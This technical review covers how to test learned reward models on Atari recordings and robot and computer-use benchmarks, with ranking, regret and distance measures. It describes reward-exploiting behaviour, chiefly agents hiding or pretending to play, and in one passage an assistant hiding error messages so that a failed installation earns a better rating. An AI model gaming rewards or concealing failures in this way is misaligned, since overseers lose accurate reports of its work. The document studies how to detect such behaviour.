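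A real network only approximates the advantage, and small errors can add up. If it gives 0.02 to waiting behind a shelter, where the correct figure is 0 or less, the agent can collect 0.02 at every step. Knox and colleagues describe this in terms of loops, stretches of play that start and end in the same situation. An agent that counts later rewards in full will never end the episode if some loop has a positive total reward, and will try to end it if every loop has a negative total.

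The test of the prediction based on loops used 90 small grid worlds with artificial preferences. Each of 1,080 runs compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that chose the action the function rated highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference fitted the prediction.

These errors can cause the same behaviour as survival bias, but they vary between situations, so subtracting one constant can't remove them all. Atari is especially difficult because the reward models in the 2017 and 2018 studies received only screen images, not the agent's actions, so they would have had to infer the action from movement on the screen.

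A tester can find out what labellers respond to by pairing a clip of an agent idling in a promising place with a clip of good play from a poor position. Labellers who judge by where a clip ends should tend to prefer the idle agent, while those who judge the agent's decisions should prefer the good play. The 2017 guide told contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people can fully do this. They think people rarely choose without being influenced by where a clip starts, where it ends and how lucky the agent was.

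### Labellers who can't see everything

When people can't see part of what an agent does, they have to guess, and the agent can gain from their guesses. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses when this leads to bad behaviour. Its example is an assistant that installs software while a person reads a log of its work. The assistant can skip a difficult installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

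Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the person thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they rate the log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The hidden failure therefore looks better than the visible one, even though it is worse. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so the learned reward favours suppressing them. With these numbers, the person would have to be more than 80% sure of a hidden failure to rate the silent log below a visible failure.

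Lang and colleagues distinguish two errors. Overestimation is the amount by which the person's rating exceeds the true return, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. For any policy, on average,

rated return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

If neither the truly best policy nor the one the person's ratings favour is best by both standards, the favoured policy has a higher rated return and a lower true return than the other. Its rated return minus its true return is therefore larger, so its overestimation must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call higher overestimation deceptive inflation, though it doesn't require any intent to deceive. Lower underestimation is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true return to make its good work more visible. In their example, the assistant prints a long log that the person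 doesn't want, because the person would otherwise suspect that it had skipped the job.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The same events always produce the same view for the person.
- The person forms a belief about everything that happened, and chooses between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the expected return.
- There are unlimited comparisons, and the agent finds the best policy under the learned reward.
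- The learning method wrongly assumes that the person sees everything.

Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't calculate expected returns or form beliefs about every detail, so they consider their model of human choice optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. Their experiments confirm the theory, but they used simulated people in two small installation tasks and don't show how often human labellers cause such failures. The problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because they can then work out its average return without seeing anything.

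*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents and restates it as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the ratings overestimate it, relative to the better policy, by at least the difference in their true returns. If a shooter averages 300 points and a hider 0, the hider can look best only if the ratings overestimate it by at least 300 points more than they overestimate the shooter.

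Labellers of Atari clips see the screen, but only for a second or two. If a ship in Beam Rider fires and misses, they can't tell whether the next shot will hit or whether the player is missing on purpose. A labeller who assumes that an active player will soon score will rate pretended play too highly. *RLHS* (2025) argues that feedback can mislead when people are unsure what will happen next, as well as when they can't see what is happening now.

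*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that a reward model can be trained on only what the labeller saw. This removes the mismatch between what the labeller and the model see, but the model still can't separate good from bad behaviour if both look the same in every clip. Longer clips may help with pretended play, since more of them will show whether the shots ever land. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, and that in Atari longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

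## Choosing test behaviours and having the reward rank them

Good labels don't guarantee a good reward, so a tester also needs to score examples of avoidance with the finished reward and see where they rank. The most direct test of this kind is in the 2020 study by Brown and colleagues. One author played the test behaviours by hand in Space Invaders, Beam Rider and Enduro, apparently once each. For each game, the researchers learned a reward from 12 ranked demonstrations and compared each recording's learned return with its true score.

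### Eight ways to play Space Invaders

The learned returns below are averages over a large sample of reward functions that fit the ranked demonstrations. The behaviours appear in order from highest to lowest learned return.

| Behaviour | What the player did | Learned return | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Played as well as possible | 198.3 | 515 | 1,225 |
| Hide | Stayed behind a shelter and didn't shoot | 83.0 | 0 | 938 |
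| Miss | Fired without hitting any aliens and avoided lasers | 66.0 | 0 | 867 |
| Every other | Shot only the aliens in the second and fourth columns | 56.2 | 315 | 728 |
| Shoot shelters | Fired at the player's own shelters | 47.0 | 80 | 712 |
| Flee | Kept moving to avoid lasers and didn't shoot | 45.1 | 0 | 722 |
| Hold 'n fire | Fired rapidly without dodging | 44.3 | 210 | 638 |
| Pessimal | Moved into enemy fire and didn't shoot | 0.5 | 0 | 266 |

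The learned reward ranked the best player first and the self-destructive one last, but ranked some of those in between wrongly. Hiding earned no points but ranked above "every other", which earned 315. Deliberate missing also ranked above "every other", and fleeing ranked slightly above "hold 'n fire", which earned 210 points.

Brown and colleagues concluded that the length of a recording had a strong effect on its learned return. Sorting the eight recordings by length gives almost the same order as the table, so step count alone would have ranked them about as well as the learned reward did. Only "flee" and "shoot shelters" swap places, and their lengths differ by ten steps.

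A constant bonus for each step can't be the whole explanation, though, because subtracting a single constant from the reward at every step can't put both "hide" and "pessimal" below "every other". Moving "hide" below "every other" requires a constant greater than (83.0 − 56.2) / (938 − 728) = 0.128. But any constant greater than (56.2 − 0.5) / (728 − 266) = 0.121 moves "pessimal" above "every other", because the "pessimal" recording is so short.

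### The same recordings cut to 600 steps

The researchers scored only the first 600 steps of each recording to remove the effect of length. They left out "Pessimal" because it had ended by then.

| Behaviour | Learned return, first 600 steps | True score, full episode |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 47.8 | 515 |
| Hold 'n fire | 40.9 | 210 |
| Every other | 34.6 | 315 |
| Shoot shelters | 33.0 | 80 |
| Hide | 32.4 | 0 |
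| Flee | 31.3 | 0 |
| Miss | 30.0 | 0 |

Now all four behaviours that scored points rank above the three that didn't, and "miss" has fallen from third place to last. The learned reward evidently contains some information about successful shooting that the differences in length had obscured. But some gaps are small. "Shoot shelters" is only 0.6 ahead of "hide", and one lucky or unlucky recording could reverse their order.

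The caption of the original table mistakenly gives the length as 6,000 steps, and the error is repeated in the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020). The text of both works gives 600, which must be right because the longest recording lasted 1,225 steps.

A more serious flaw is that the true scores still cover the full episodes. This doesn't affect the three avoiding behaviours, since a player who scores nothing in a whole episode also scores nothing in its first 600 steps. But it leaves the order of the scoring behaviours uncertain. If each player had scored at a steady rate, "every other" would have had about 260 points after 600 steps, "good" about 252 and "hold 'n fire" about 197. The learned reward's ranking, which put "good" first, may then have been wrong.

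It also placed "hold 'n fire" above "every other", which looks like an error. That order would be right only if "every other" scored more than 105 of its 315 points in its last 128 steps. This is possible but unlikely, since it would be about twice its average scoring rate.

If both tables use the same learned reward, comparing them reveals another problem. "Hide" collected 32.4 in its first 600 steps and 50.6 in the remaining 338, so its average reward per step was almost three times as high after step 600 as before it, even though the player never hit anything. The cut removed the part of the episode in which hiding earned the most, so the corrected ranking doesn't show that the reward handles hiding well throughout the game. A tester could check this by also comparing the behaviours over a later stretch, such as steps 400 to 600, or by starting all of them from the same saved position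 late in a game.

### Pretended play in Beam Rider and Enduro

The other two games had four recordings each. All the Beam Rider recordings lasted 1,000 steps, and all the Enduro ones 3,325.

| Game | Behaviour | What the player did | Learned return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Good | Played well | 12.4 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider | Bad | Tried to play but did poorly | 10.7 | 396 |
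| Beam Rider | Adversarial | Moved and shot but tried not to hit enemies | 8.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider | Pessimal | Moved into enemy fire and didn't shoot | 6.6 | 0 |
| Enduro | Good | Tried to race well | 246.7 | 177 |
| Enduro | Periodic | Alternately passed cars and let them pass | 230.0 | 44 |
| Enduro | Neutral | Stayed level with the last car | 190.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Ram | Drove fast into as many cars as possible | 148.4 | 0 |

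The learned reward ranked all the Beam Rider behaviours correctly. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that it rewards destroying enemies and avoiding their fire, and not just flying around and shooting. The pretending player was meant to miss, but its 176 points mean that some shots hit. This made the test slightly easier than intended, because a perfect pretender would have given the reward no hits to detect. The set also had no player who dodged well without shooting, although that kind of behaviour had ranked too high in Space Invaders.

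In Enduro, the recordings were equally long without being cut. Even a no-op policy lasted about 3,322 steps, so bad driving doesn't seem to end the race sooner. The learned reward ranked the two scoring behaviours in the right order and placed both above "neutral" and "ram". Those two both scored zero, so their scores can't determine which should rank higher.

The gaps between the learned returns are less convincing than their order. "Good" scored 133 points more than "periodic", but its learned return was only 16.7 higher. "Periodic" scored 44 points more than "neutral", and its learned return was 39.2 higher. An agent training on this reward would have a strong incentive to start passing cars but a much weaker one to stop letting them pass it again. A tester should therefore look at the gaps as well as the order.

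### The dodging agent and its rivals

Brown and colleagues also tested three trained agents in Beam Rider over the first 2,000 steps of their episodes. One was the agent that dodged left and right between firing lanes.

| Agent | Learned return | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 68.1 | 649.4 |
| Trained on the game's score | 36.7 | 2,135.2 |
| Dodging left and right | 28.8 | 2.2 |

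The learned reward correctly ranked the dodging agent last, but that agent had learned to exploit an earlier version of the reward, and the final version may not have had the same faults. The agent trained on the final version is a harder test. Its learned return was nearly twice that of the agent trained on the game's score, but it scored less than a third of the points. The recordings were equally long, so length can't explain the wrong ranking.

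The comparison might look different over whole games. Agents trained on the learned reward averaged more than 5,000 points per episode in Beam Rider, partly because they survived so long. Scores from recordings cut to equal length show how well an agent plays during that stretch but leave out the points it would have earned later. When survival leads to more points, as it can in Beam Rider, a tester should compare agents over both equal stretches and whole episodes, and state which ranking each error comes from.

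Brown and Niekum (2019) found similar errors in an earlier workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. They trained two agents on versions of their learned reward for Beam Rider, then evaluated these agents alongside others trained on the game's score.

| Agent | Learned return | True score | Steps | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent trained on a learned reward | 97.4 | 878.7 | 8,228 | 0.0118 |
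| Second agent trained on a learned reward | 76.7 | 1,842.6 | 7,271 | 0.0105 |
| Best agent trained on the game's score | 20.7 | 2,618.5 | 2,963 | 0.0070 |

The average learned reward per step is still higher for the two agents that scored less. The first one scored only 44 points in its worst episode, so it may sometimes have played much like the dodging agent. Brown and Niekum found the learned rewards less useful for ranking agents in some games, and suspected that the network's features fitted the 12 ranked demonstrations too closely.

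A test set should therefore include at least one agent trained on the reward under test. Agents trained on earlier versions are useful too, because their tricks may still work.

### Which behaviours to include

The Space Invaders recordings suggest five kinds of behaviour.

| Kind | Example in Space Invaders | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Good | Whether the reward recognises good play at all |
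| Partly skilled | Every other, hold 'n fire | Whether modest scoring ranks above safe play without scoring |
| Avoiding | Hide, flee | Whether the reward overrates survival |
| Pretending | Miss | Whether activity counts as success |
| Self-destructive | Pessimal | Whether the reward distinguishes harm from harmless failure |

The partly skilled players matter most for detecting avoidance. If the researchers had recorded only "good", "hide" and "pessimal", the learned reward would have passed, with returns of 198.3, 83.0 and 0.5. The error appeared only when they compared hiding with a player who scored some points but died sooner. Ideally, the set would include several levels of partial skill, to show how well an agent must play before the reward ranks it above one that hides.

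Each pretending player should also have a counterpart that differs only in whether it succeeds. In the Space Invaders set, "miss" and "hold 'n fire" both shoot, but only one avoids lasers, so a difference in their returns could come from dodging lasers or from hitting aliens. A cleaner pair would use the same movements and rate of fire, with one player timing its shots to hit aliens and the other timing them to pass between aliens.

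Later work has developed this idea mostly outside games. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built a test from 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks. They compare successful recordings with failures that share some feature of success:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
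- It handles an object successfully but chooses the wrong object or puts it in the wrong place.
- It achieves the goal and then undoes it, for instance by knocking over a shelf after putting books on it.

The test also includes cases where the camera can't show the decisive moment. For each comparison, it specifies either which recording should score higher or that the reward model should decline to judge. It doesn't specify an exact reward, so the same test can be used on models with different reward scales.

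The first kind of failure closely resembles pretended play. Three of the 27 systems tested gave at least half the failures from the first two groups a final score as high as that of the median successful recording of the same task. Other systems rarely scored failures this high, so the mistake is not inevitable.

Liang and colleagues say such failures are rare in ordinary recordings, so a random sample would contain too few of them. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) make a similar argument about training data for robot reward models, which comes mainly from successful behaviour. They examined three current models and found that all three overrated behaviour people would penalise, including unsafe actions and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task.

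Tests for agents that operate a computer through its screen also deliberately include convincing failures. *OSReward* (2026) contains 1,019 recordings, 284 of which form a hard subset. Human annotators disagreed on most of this subset. Failures make up 70% of it, and many look like completed tasks. A game tester could similarly show people short clips and keep those in which they mistake avoidance or pretended play for good play.

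Recordings that mix good and bad play are also useful. *CUARewardBench* (2025) labels good actions within failed computer tasks and bad actions within successful ones, especially harmful actions that look reasonable. A simple example from games is "Periodic" in Enduro, where the player passes cars and then gives up the gains. Another would be a Space Invaders player who shoots well for 300 steps and then hides. Scoring the two parts separately would show whether the learned reward drops when the shooting stops.

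Finally, a tester should rank the same recordings by length alone. If that ranking is as good as the learned reward's, the test hasn't shown that the reward measures the quality of play. Liang and colleagues use a similar control, which ignores the video and returns only the elapsed time. This control got a perfect 1.000 on a common measure of whether scores rise over the course of successful recordings, higher than any of the real systems.

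Brown's thesis applies the same idea to training by giving agents one point for every step they survive. These agents averaged 624 points in Space Invaders, more than the average demonstration, but scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing. A decent score in Space Invaders is therefore weak evidence that a reward captures more than survival.

### Recording and scoring the behaviours

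One recording per behaviour is too few to judge small differences between behaviours, because even the same trained agent can score very differently from one episode to the next. In Space Invaders, one agent that Brown and colleagues trained averaged about 1,119 points over 30 episodes, with a standard deviation of 483. The researchers averaged 100 episodes for each trained test agent, but they used only one recording of each hand-played behaviour.

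The number of recordings needed depends on how much the learned return varies and how small a gap matters. If the returns for each of two behaviours have a standard deviation s, and each behaviour has n recordings, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s × √(2 / n)

As a rough rule, the gap should be at least twice this amount. Suppose s is 3 in the 600-step test. A tester would need about 15 recordings of each behaviour for the gap of 2.2 between "every other" and "hide", and about 200 for the gap of 0.6 between "shoot shelters" and "hide". The tester can estimate s from five or ten recordings and then decide which comparisons are worth recording more. A simple program can play "hide" or "hold 'n fire", so people only need to record the behaviours that are harder to automate. Using several players would also help separate the behaviour from one person's habits.

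The software should save the learned reward and the true reward at every step. The tester can then sum both over the same steps, which would have avoided the mismatch in the 600-step table. The tester can also try several lengths and starting points without recording anything again.

Saving the player's actions and the game's starting state also helps, because the tester can replay a recording if something is missing. Replays need checking, since random events can change the result. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes replaying 327 recordings of computer tasks three times each and removing the six that didn't end in a stable state.

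The tester should hide anything on the screen that reveals the score, both when learning the reward and when testing it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports that in Seaquest, the score display affected a learned reward more consistently than any other part of the screen. The network didn't need to read the digits, since any change in them meant that the player had scored. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mainly on the position of the ball, so finding no reliance on the score display in one game doesn't rule it out in another.

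Brown and colleagues also hid less obvious clues, such as the level number and the number of lives left. To check for other clues, a tester can cover more of the display and score the same recordings again. The new returns need careful interpretation because a network may also react to the unfamiliar blank area, but covering the same area in every recording at least makes the comparison fair. If "miss" then rises above a player who scores in the ranking, the original ranking probably depended on the display.

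## Counting the ranking errors

A tester who has the learned return and the true score of every recording can use several measures to summarise how well the two agree. Some count mistakes, some weight mistakes by how serious they are, and a few compare the reward functions without ranking any behaviour. The same reward can look much better on one measure than on another.

The Space Invaders recordings that Brown and colleagues published in 2020 are a convenient example. The error counts, regrets and correlations here are new calculations from the published returns and scores, not results from the 2020 paper. They all cover the same seven behaviours, excluding "pessimal" because it ended before step 600.

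### Misordered pairs

The pairwise error is the share of behaviour pairs that the learned reward orders differently from the true reward. Seven behaviours make 21 pairs, but "hide", "flee" and "miss" all scored zero on the true reward, so the three pairs among them have no correct order and are left out. Over full episodes, the learned reward gets 8 of the remaining 18 pairs wrong (44%), compared with about 9 for random guessing.

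This count can include mistakes that have nothing to do with avoidance. A more specific test compares each of the four behaviours that scored with each of the three avoiding behaviours, which didn't. The learned reward gets 7 of these 12 pairs wrong. It ranks "every other" and "shoot shelters" below both "hide" and "miss", and "hold 'n fire" below all three avoiding behaviours. Three of the five correct pairs involve "good", so among the weaker players the reward gets 7 of 9 pairs wrong.

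With the recordings cut to 600 steps, only 1 of the 18 pairs is ranked wrongly, and none of the 12 pairs is. The remaining error, which ranks "hold 'n fire" above "every other", is a doubtful case.

A simpler correction, dividing each return by the episode's length, still leaves 5 of the 12 pairs in the wrong order. It turns a bonus of c per step into the same c for every behaviour, but it keeps the late stretch in which "hide" earned the most per step. As a result, "hide" averages 0.088 per step and "every other" only 0.077.

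Averaging also changes what counts as good play. A player who scores 30 points in 60 steps and then dies averages 0.5 points per step, more than the 0.42 that "good" averaged over a much longer game.

These counts are less precise than they look because the 18 pairs come from only seven recordings. One unusual recording of "hide" could change the results for four pairs. A tester with several recordings per behaviour can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the recordings at random and recounting the errors. Redrawing the pairs instead would understate the uncertainty.

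### What a wrong choice costs

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. For a set of recorded behaviours, it is the best true score in the set minus the true score of the behaviour that the learned reward ranks first. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) calls this difference the absolute regret. Its relative regret is the same difference as a share of the best reward.

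In Space Invaders, the learned reward ranks "good" first, so the regret is zero despite the eight misordered pairs. If "good" is not among the candidates, the reward ranks "hide" first. "Hide" scored 0 and the best candidate, "every other", scored 315, so the regret is 315 points, or 100%. Dividing by length doesn't help, because "hide" still comes first. In the 600-step version, the reward ranks "hold 'n fire" first, and the regret is 105 points.

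Removing the best player is a realistic test. An agent early in training may be able to hide or shoot a few aliens, but it can't yet play like "good", so the order of the weaker behaviours affects what it learns next. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point. If a person prefers situation A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A and nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's last choice.

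Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, proves that the largest regret over all possible sets of candidates equals the largest true gap between two behaviours that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order, so a tester doesn't have to try every set. The largest such gap is 315 points over full episodes and 105 over the first 600 steps.

Regret in one task may be a poor guide to regret in another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that must balance a short path against a smooth one. Two estimates of the user's preferences were equally close to the truth, but the robot's chosen path lost 0.08 of reward with one and 0.52 with the other. When the destination changed, the robot lost 0.17 with the first estimate and nothing with the second. They also prove that a robot can lose any amount of reward even when the learned weights are arbitrarily close to the true ones, because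 a small change in the weights can make it switch to a completely different path. In a game, a tester should therefore measure regret from several starting positions and levels.

### Rank correlation and the trajectory alignment coefficient

Kendall's correlation turns the pair counts into a number between −1 and 1. With P correctly ordered pairs, Q misordered ones and no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

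A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses a version that allows for ties. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return under a reward function:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

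Here X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The true score can replace the person's ranking. Over full Space Invaders episodes, P is 10, Q is 8, X is 0 and Y is 3, so the coefficient is 2 / √(18 × 21), or 0.10. Over the first 600 steps, it is 0.82. With these ties, the coefficient can't exceed 0.93 unless the learned reward also gives the three avoiding behaviours exactly the same return, so a tester should report the highest possible value next to the result.

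Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. Safe driving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A reckless driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks recklessness above staying parked, while most people would do the opposite. The other five pairs are ranked correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Here the avoiding behaviour, staying parked, deserves the higher rank, because what people want from a car differs from what earns points in Space Invaders.

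They also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. The 11 participants, all with experience in reinforcement learning, chose the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. Most preferred a version that added a chart of the individual rankings. Some found the coefficient too aggregated on its own, which is a good reason to publish the list of misordered pairs with it.

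In that grid world, 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200. Atari may well need more, and variety matters at least as much as number. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the work from tuning rewards to learning them and keeps the same formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used it to compare learned rewards with true ones in pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and highway driving. The comparison ranked 500 trajectories from the same starting situation, all recorded while an agent trained on the true reward.

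Such a sample may contain few agents that hide or stall. The earlier reward of 0.01 per step would get a perfect coefficient of 1 if it were tested only on the four saved Beam Rider agents. When the no-op policy is added, the reward misranks 4 of the 10 pairs, and the coefficient falls to 0.2.

### Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points on a plot of learned return against true score follow a straight line. Unlike Kendall's, it depends on the sizes of the gaps, so one extreme behaviour can dominate it. Over full episodes in Space Invaders it is 0.71, even though the learned reward misorders nearly half the pairs. Almost all of the agreement comes from "good", which is far ahead on both measures. Without it, the correlation is −0.36.

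| Measure | Full episodes | Return divided by length | First 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misordered pairs, out of 18 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Scoring against avoiding, wrong out of 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Regret with all seven behaviours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret without "good" | 315 | 315 | 105 |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Pearson's correlation without "good" | −0.36 | −0.03 | 0.68 |

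The second and fourth rows are the most useful for testing avoidance. The second shows directly whether the reward is higher for avoiding than for scoring, and the fourth shows how many points the agent could lose as a result.

### How much regret a correlation allows

Many studies report only a correlation, and readers use a high one to justify choosing by the evaluator's ranking. Viola's paper, published in November 2026, calculates how much such a choice could lose. It covers any substitute for an expensive real test, such as a simulator for robots or a language model that judges answers, but the mathematics also applies to a learned reward that ranks recorded agents.

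By the main theorem, a correlation guarantees less as the number of candidates grows. With K candidates, some evaluator with correlation r could choose the worst possible one unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92 / K. The exact threshold for r is about 0.71 for five candidates and 0.85 for ten. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing with fifteen or more candidates.

An evaluator can make many small mistakes without much effect on its correlation, because correlation depends on squared errors. Suppose the true scores of two behaviours differ by g. If each estimate is off by g/2 towards the other, the behaviours look equal, and the total squared error is 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2. The loss from then picking the wrong one is g. Halving the gap halves this loss but reduces the squared error to a quarter.

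The highest of 51 correlations reported in eleven papers on robot evaluation was 0.995. A correlation that high still allows a loss of 14.4 percentage points in the robot's success rate. With five candidates, the correlation must be about 0.9995 to guarantee that the loss is at most five points.

For seven behaviours, Viola's formula puts the threshold at about 0.79, so the Space Invaders correlation of 0.71 guarantees nothing by itself. Knowing the seven true scores helps only a little. A reward that rated "good", "every other" and "shoot shelters" at 303 each and gave the remaining four behaviours their true scores would have a correlation of 0.77, higher than the real reward's 0.71. But the slightest further error could rank "shoot shelters" first and lose 435 of the 515 points. The same calculation for the 600-step correlation of 0.89 allows a loss of 305 points.

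Viola recommends a different statistic, the mean maximum rank violation. For each behaviour, it takes the largest true gap to any behaviour that the evaluator misorders with it, then averages these gaps. In the 600-step version, the evaluator misorders only "every other" and "hold 'n fire", which are 105 points apart, so the average is (105 + 105) / 7 = 30. If the evaluator ranks a single behaviour first, the regret is at most K/2 times this average, or 3.5 × 30 = 105 points, about a third of the limit from the correlation. Over full episodes the average is about 214, and the resulting limit exceeds 515 points, so it guarantees nothing either.

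All these limits describe the worst case. In Viola's simulations with random errors, the largest loss that a correlation allowed was 31 to 180 times the average loss. A tester choosing among several finished agents can therefore expect to do much better than the limit. An agent in training is different because it may find behaviour that nobody recorded. Viola shows that even for one new candidate similar to the tested ones, a limit that holds 95% of the time can't always be informative with fewer than 19 tested candidates. An agent that has learned to exploit the reward isn't similar to the tested ones, so no number of ordinary recordings would establish such a limit for it.

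### Plots of learned against true reward

A plot can show details that a single correlation leaves out. In their 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues cut play into stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted the learned reward of each stretch against its true reward. If the learned reward were perfect apart from its scale and zero point, all the dots would lie on a straight line.

In Enduro, the learned reward agreed closely with the true reward, especially over 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, the reward learned from human answers didn't distinguish between covering one tile and two over 25 steps, but it agreed well with the true reward over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward matched the score when it was learned from a program's answers but not when it was learned from people's.

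Agreement improves over longer stretches because errors can cancel while differences in skill add up. Suppose players typically differ by 10 points per 25 steps, and the learned reward makes random errors of about 20 points per 25 steps. The correlation over 25 steps is

10 / √(10² + 20²) = 0.45

A stretch of 1,000 steps contains 40 of these pieces. The differences in skill grow to 400 points, but independent errors grow only with the square root of 40, to about 126. The correlation becomes

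400 / √(400² + 126²) = 0.95

The long plot would look excellent even though the errors in each short piece are twice as large as the differences between players. The errors cancel only because ordinary play passes through both overrated and underrated moments. An agent that finds a moment overrated by 20 points and repeats it 40 times collects 800 points of undeserved reward, twice the typical difference between players. Short stretches are therefore the better place to look for exploitable errors. A tester should pay the most attention to the dots far above the line and watch the clips they represent.

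Ibarz and colleagues made their plots with agents that had already trained successfully, so they show little about behaviour those agents avoided, such as the stalling that other agents later learned from frozen reward models. Plots of equal-length stretches of play also can't reveal survival bias, but a third plot of whole episodes would.

### Comparing reward functions directly

Another group of measures compares two reward functions moment by moment, without ranking any behaviour. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It compares the two functions' rewards on transitions, each consisting of a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′.

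A simple correlation between the rewards for single transitions would be misleading, because rewards can look different and still lead to the same best behaviour. One such difference is shaping. Give each situation a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a situation with a higher number and pays when it leaves. Over endless play these amounts cancel except for −Φ at the start, which is the same for every policy that starts there. EPIC removes shaping before it compares anything:

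1. Choose a coverage distribution, the mixture of transitions to test on. Usually it comes from recorded play.
2. Convert each reward R to a standard form, C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random.
3. Calculate Pearson's correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the chosen transitions.
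4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The coverage distribution, like a set of test behaviours, determines which errors can show up. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward called Mirage that matched the true one everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using transitions from random play, expert play and a mixture of both. An agent trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.19.

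| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | True return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than both useful rewards when tested on random or expert play, because random players rarely reached the remote spot and experts had no reason to go there. A mixture of the two exposed the error because the expert moves led round the wall and the random moves then strayed from the path. A shelter in Space Invaders could be missed in the same way if all the test recordings came from players who kept attacking. A tester should therefore add transitions from hiding and stalling to the mixture.

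EPIC also comes with a limit on regret. The loss from training perfectly on one reward instead of the other is at most

16 × K × (size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here K is the maximum ratio of how often the best policies make any transition to how often that transition occurs in the coverage distribution, not a number of candidates. If the learned reward's best policy hides in a place that the test data never include, no finite K works and the limit no longer applies. The limit is loose even with good coverage, because at γ = 0.99 it multiplies the distance by 1,600, and then by K and the size of the reward.

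The standard form also creates a practical problem because it pairs situations at random and so needs rewards for jumps that can't happen. In Space Invaders, for example, the change in score for a jump between two unrelated screens is undefined. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with a grid of 100 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

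Later distances deal with parts of this:

- DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, uses transitions that are closer to physically possible ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues find that it is still very sensitive to missing transitions.
- *STARC* (2023) describes a general family of distances that also remove shaping and differences in scale. Members of the family limit worst-case regret from below as well as above, so a large distance is evidence of a real problem. EPIC has no lower limit. The versions that tracked regret best need an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, which takes far more computing.
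- SRRD, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, is Nyanhongo and colleagues' own proposal. It adds further averages to EPIC's standard form so that missing transitions distort the result less.

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD in settings that included Montezuma's Revenge and StarCraft II. It identified which rewards came from the same agent better than the earlier distances did. This is useful evidence that SRRD works with incomplete data, but identifying agents is a different task from detecting that a reward overrates hiding.

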